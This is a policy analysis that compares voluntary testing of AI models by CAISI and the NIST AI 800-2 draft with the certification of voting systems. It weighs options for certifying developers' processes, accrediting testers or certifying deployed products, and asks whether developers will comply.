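The clearest sign that anyone uses the draft on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, comes from other governments' testing bodies. The international network that links them published best practices in July 2026 that refer readers to the draft for more on testing AI agents (NAAIMES, 2026). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network was partly citing itself. CAISI is a member and hosted the December 2025 meeting where members worked toward a consensus.

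Federal purchasing may become more important. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a federal AI platform. But CAISI can help an agency test a product without making any particular result a condition of sale.

The Montana and Texas AI laws don't cite the evaluation drafts, though a developer could bind itself to one through its safety plan under California's SB 53. Developers have mentioned government testing in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Such a mention shows that CAISI tested the model, but not that the developer followed NIST AI 800-2 in its own tests.

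The evaluation drafts show almost no adoption so far on the four measures. That is normal for documents less than a year old. A state that required version 2.0 of the voting guidelines in its first year would have found no product to buy that met it. In 2026, NIST published a report that outlines a possible way to evaluate whether an AI standard meets goals such as reducing harm (NIST).

### Testing by invitation and certification

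The five agreements do not count as adoption, even though they involve five of the most important developers, because taking part in testing is different from meeting a standard.

| | CAISI testing | EAC certification |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The developer gives CAISI access, or CAISI downloads a public model | The vendor applies |
| What the tester compares the product with | Often other models | A published version of the VVSG |
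| Possible results | Findings, usually private | A certificate or a refusal |
| Effect on sales | None directly | Some states forbid purchases without a certificate |

Both programs are voluntary under federal law. The last row shows the important difference for adoption. A state can make the EAC's certificate a requirement with one sentence in a statute, because the certificate already exists and anyone can look it up. If a state required "CAISI testing", a developer could comply by handing over a model, regardless of what CAISI found.

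The NSA's classified tests have a threshold, but reaching it means that a model is dangerous enough for the government to want early access, so a developer couldn't advertise the result as a mark of quality.

### How fast the models change

Certification also has to keep up with the product. The EAC certified the first system to version 2.0 of the voting guidelines 53 months after adopting that version. During those months Anthropic, which was founded the same year the EAC adopted version 2.0, announced six major models.

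| Model | Announced | Months since adoption of version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | March 14, 2023 | 25 |
| Claude 2 | July 11, 2023 | 29 |
| Claude 3 | March 4, 2024 | 37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 48 |
| Claude 4 | May 22, 2025 | 51 |

Adding Claude 2.1 and the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 would make eight.

Vendors and laboratories spent much of the 53 months getting ready, so a fairer comparison is the 14 months from the start of laboratory work on Hart's Vanguard to its certificate. If Claude 3 had entered a 14-month process on the day it was announced, it would have finished in May 2025, the month Anthropic replaced it with Claude 4. Some developers now release new models faster. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and GLM-5.3 less than two months later.

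Testing can be quick. CAISI has completed about two evaluations a month with a small budget, and the EAC approved one poll book update in three months. The difficulty is repeating a full certification for every version. A county keeps a voting machine for about ten years, so a year of testing takes up a tenth of the machine's useful life, but it could take up all of an AI model's.

### What to certify instead of a model

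One option is to certify the developer's process. An auditor could check that the developer tests every model before release, keeps the results, and has someone with the authority to delay a launch. The certificate would stay valid when the next model came out. The RABET-V method for election software is partly based on the same idea.

A company can follow a good process and still release a bad model. A compliance specialist warned in Corporate Compliance Insights that an organization can get very good at showing that it completed an assessment "without necessarily demonstrating that the right risk was assessed".

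A second option is to accredit the testers, as NIST already does for voting laboratories. Its draft on benchmarks suits this purpose better than certifying models, because it describes what a tester should do. An assessor could watch a laboratory run an evaluation and check whether it follows each practice, though NIST would first have to make the vague practices more specific. Accreditation would make test results more trustworthy, but someone else would still have to decide which results were good enough. If developers chose and paid the laboratories, AI testing would also have the same conflict of interest as voting-system testing.

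Mingyan Liu proposes a way around that conflict for the NSA's tests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA now sets the threshold and decides which models reach it, with no outside check. Liu would have federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for the trusted partners that get early access to powerful models. Liu acknowledges that the proposal would add time and cost. The threshold would stay classified.

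The third option is to certify the deployed product, such as the bank's refund agent. The agent has one job, so a regulator could set an error limit, for example no more than one wrong payment in 1,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent met that limit, a laboratory would need to run about 3,000 test cases without an error, though much of this testing could be automated. The limit could also depend on how the bank used the agent. The Princeton researchers note that 90 percent accuracy may be good enough if a person checks the work, but not if the agent acts alone.

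A product certificate would lapse or require a new test whenever the bank switched to a newer model. It also wouldn't stop someone from using the same model outside the bank's product to write malware. So product certification suits buyers who want a reliable tool, but addressing the government's concerns about hacking and weapons still requires testing the model itself.

### The case that developers will follow the guidance anyway

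Supporters of voluntary testing argue much as Andrew Burt did for the risk framework. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said the May 2026 agreements would help the center expand its work "at a critical moment". OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to avoid testing. In September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, though his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them.

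One reason to expect developers to cooperate is that their customers can ask them to. A bank choosing between two models wants results it can compare, and it can ask both developers to follow the same practices. Insurers could do the same. The Box Commons, a little-known group, argued in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results are increasingly used in insurance underwriting and outside certification, and asked NIST to cover tests done for those purposes.

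The federal government also buys AI, so a developer might reasonably worry that refusing a voluntary test would count against it, even if no contract mentioned testing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the June order "voluntary in form" but refers in its title to "mandatory implications". TechTarget questioned whether the order's review would really be voluntary for companies bidding for federal contracts.

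The risk of lawsuits gives developers another reason to follow the guidance. If a model causes harm, the injured person's lawyer can ask why the developer skipped tests that NIST had recommended. This pressure is weak while the guidance is a draft with many optional steps, but it could grow if courts began to treat the recommended practices as normal care.

The best reason for a company to volunteer its models for testing may be access to government specialists, who know things about cyberattacks and weapons that the company can't learn elsewhere and who can test in classified facilities. OpenAI got a report on two serious flaws in its product before criminals were known to have used them, and it could fix them in a day.

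### The case that they will follow it only where it costs little

That fix took little effort, however, and so does most of what the government has asked for. The best evidence of what happens when it asks for more is the length of the early-access period in the June order. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials pushed for 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

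The number of days mattered because a delay could cost the developer sales. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. A delay of 14 days would cost the developer $70 million, 30 days $150 million and 90 days $450 million. The cost would be lower if the government tested the model while the developer was still finishing it. But a competitor might release a model during the wait, and that could cost more than the lost sales.

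Liu argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes results "entirely on the basis of institutional faith", but doesn't accuse developers of dodging tests. Caroline Siegel Singh, also of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make the policy. Other critics in that story feared that the government might change or play down the center's findings to please the industry. If that happened, developers could keep cooperating with the tests at little risk to themselves.

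The agreements count against the most cynical version of this argument, because handing over a model without its safeguards carries a real security risk and five companies have accepted the principle. But the companies can end their cooperation, and no published result shows a developer canceling or long delaying a profitable model because of what CAISI found. Cooperation would be hardest if a finished model had a serious danger that would take months to fix and a competitor was about to release its own. CAISI keeps most of its findings private, so this may already have happened without the public knowing what the developer chose.
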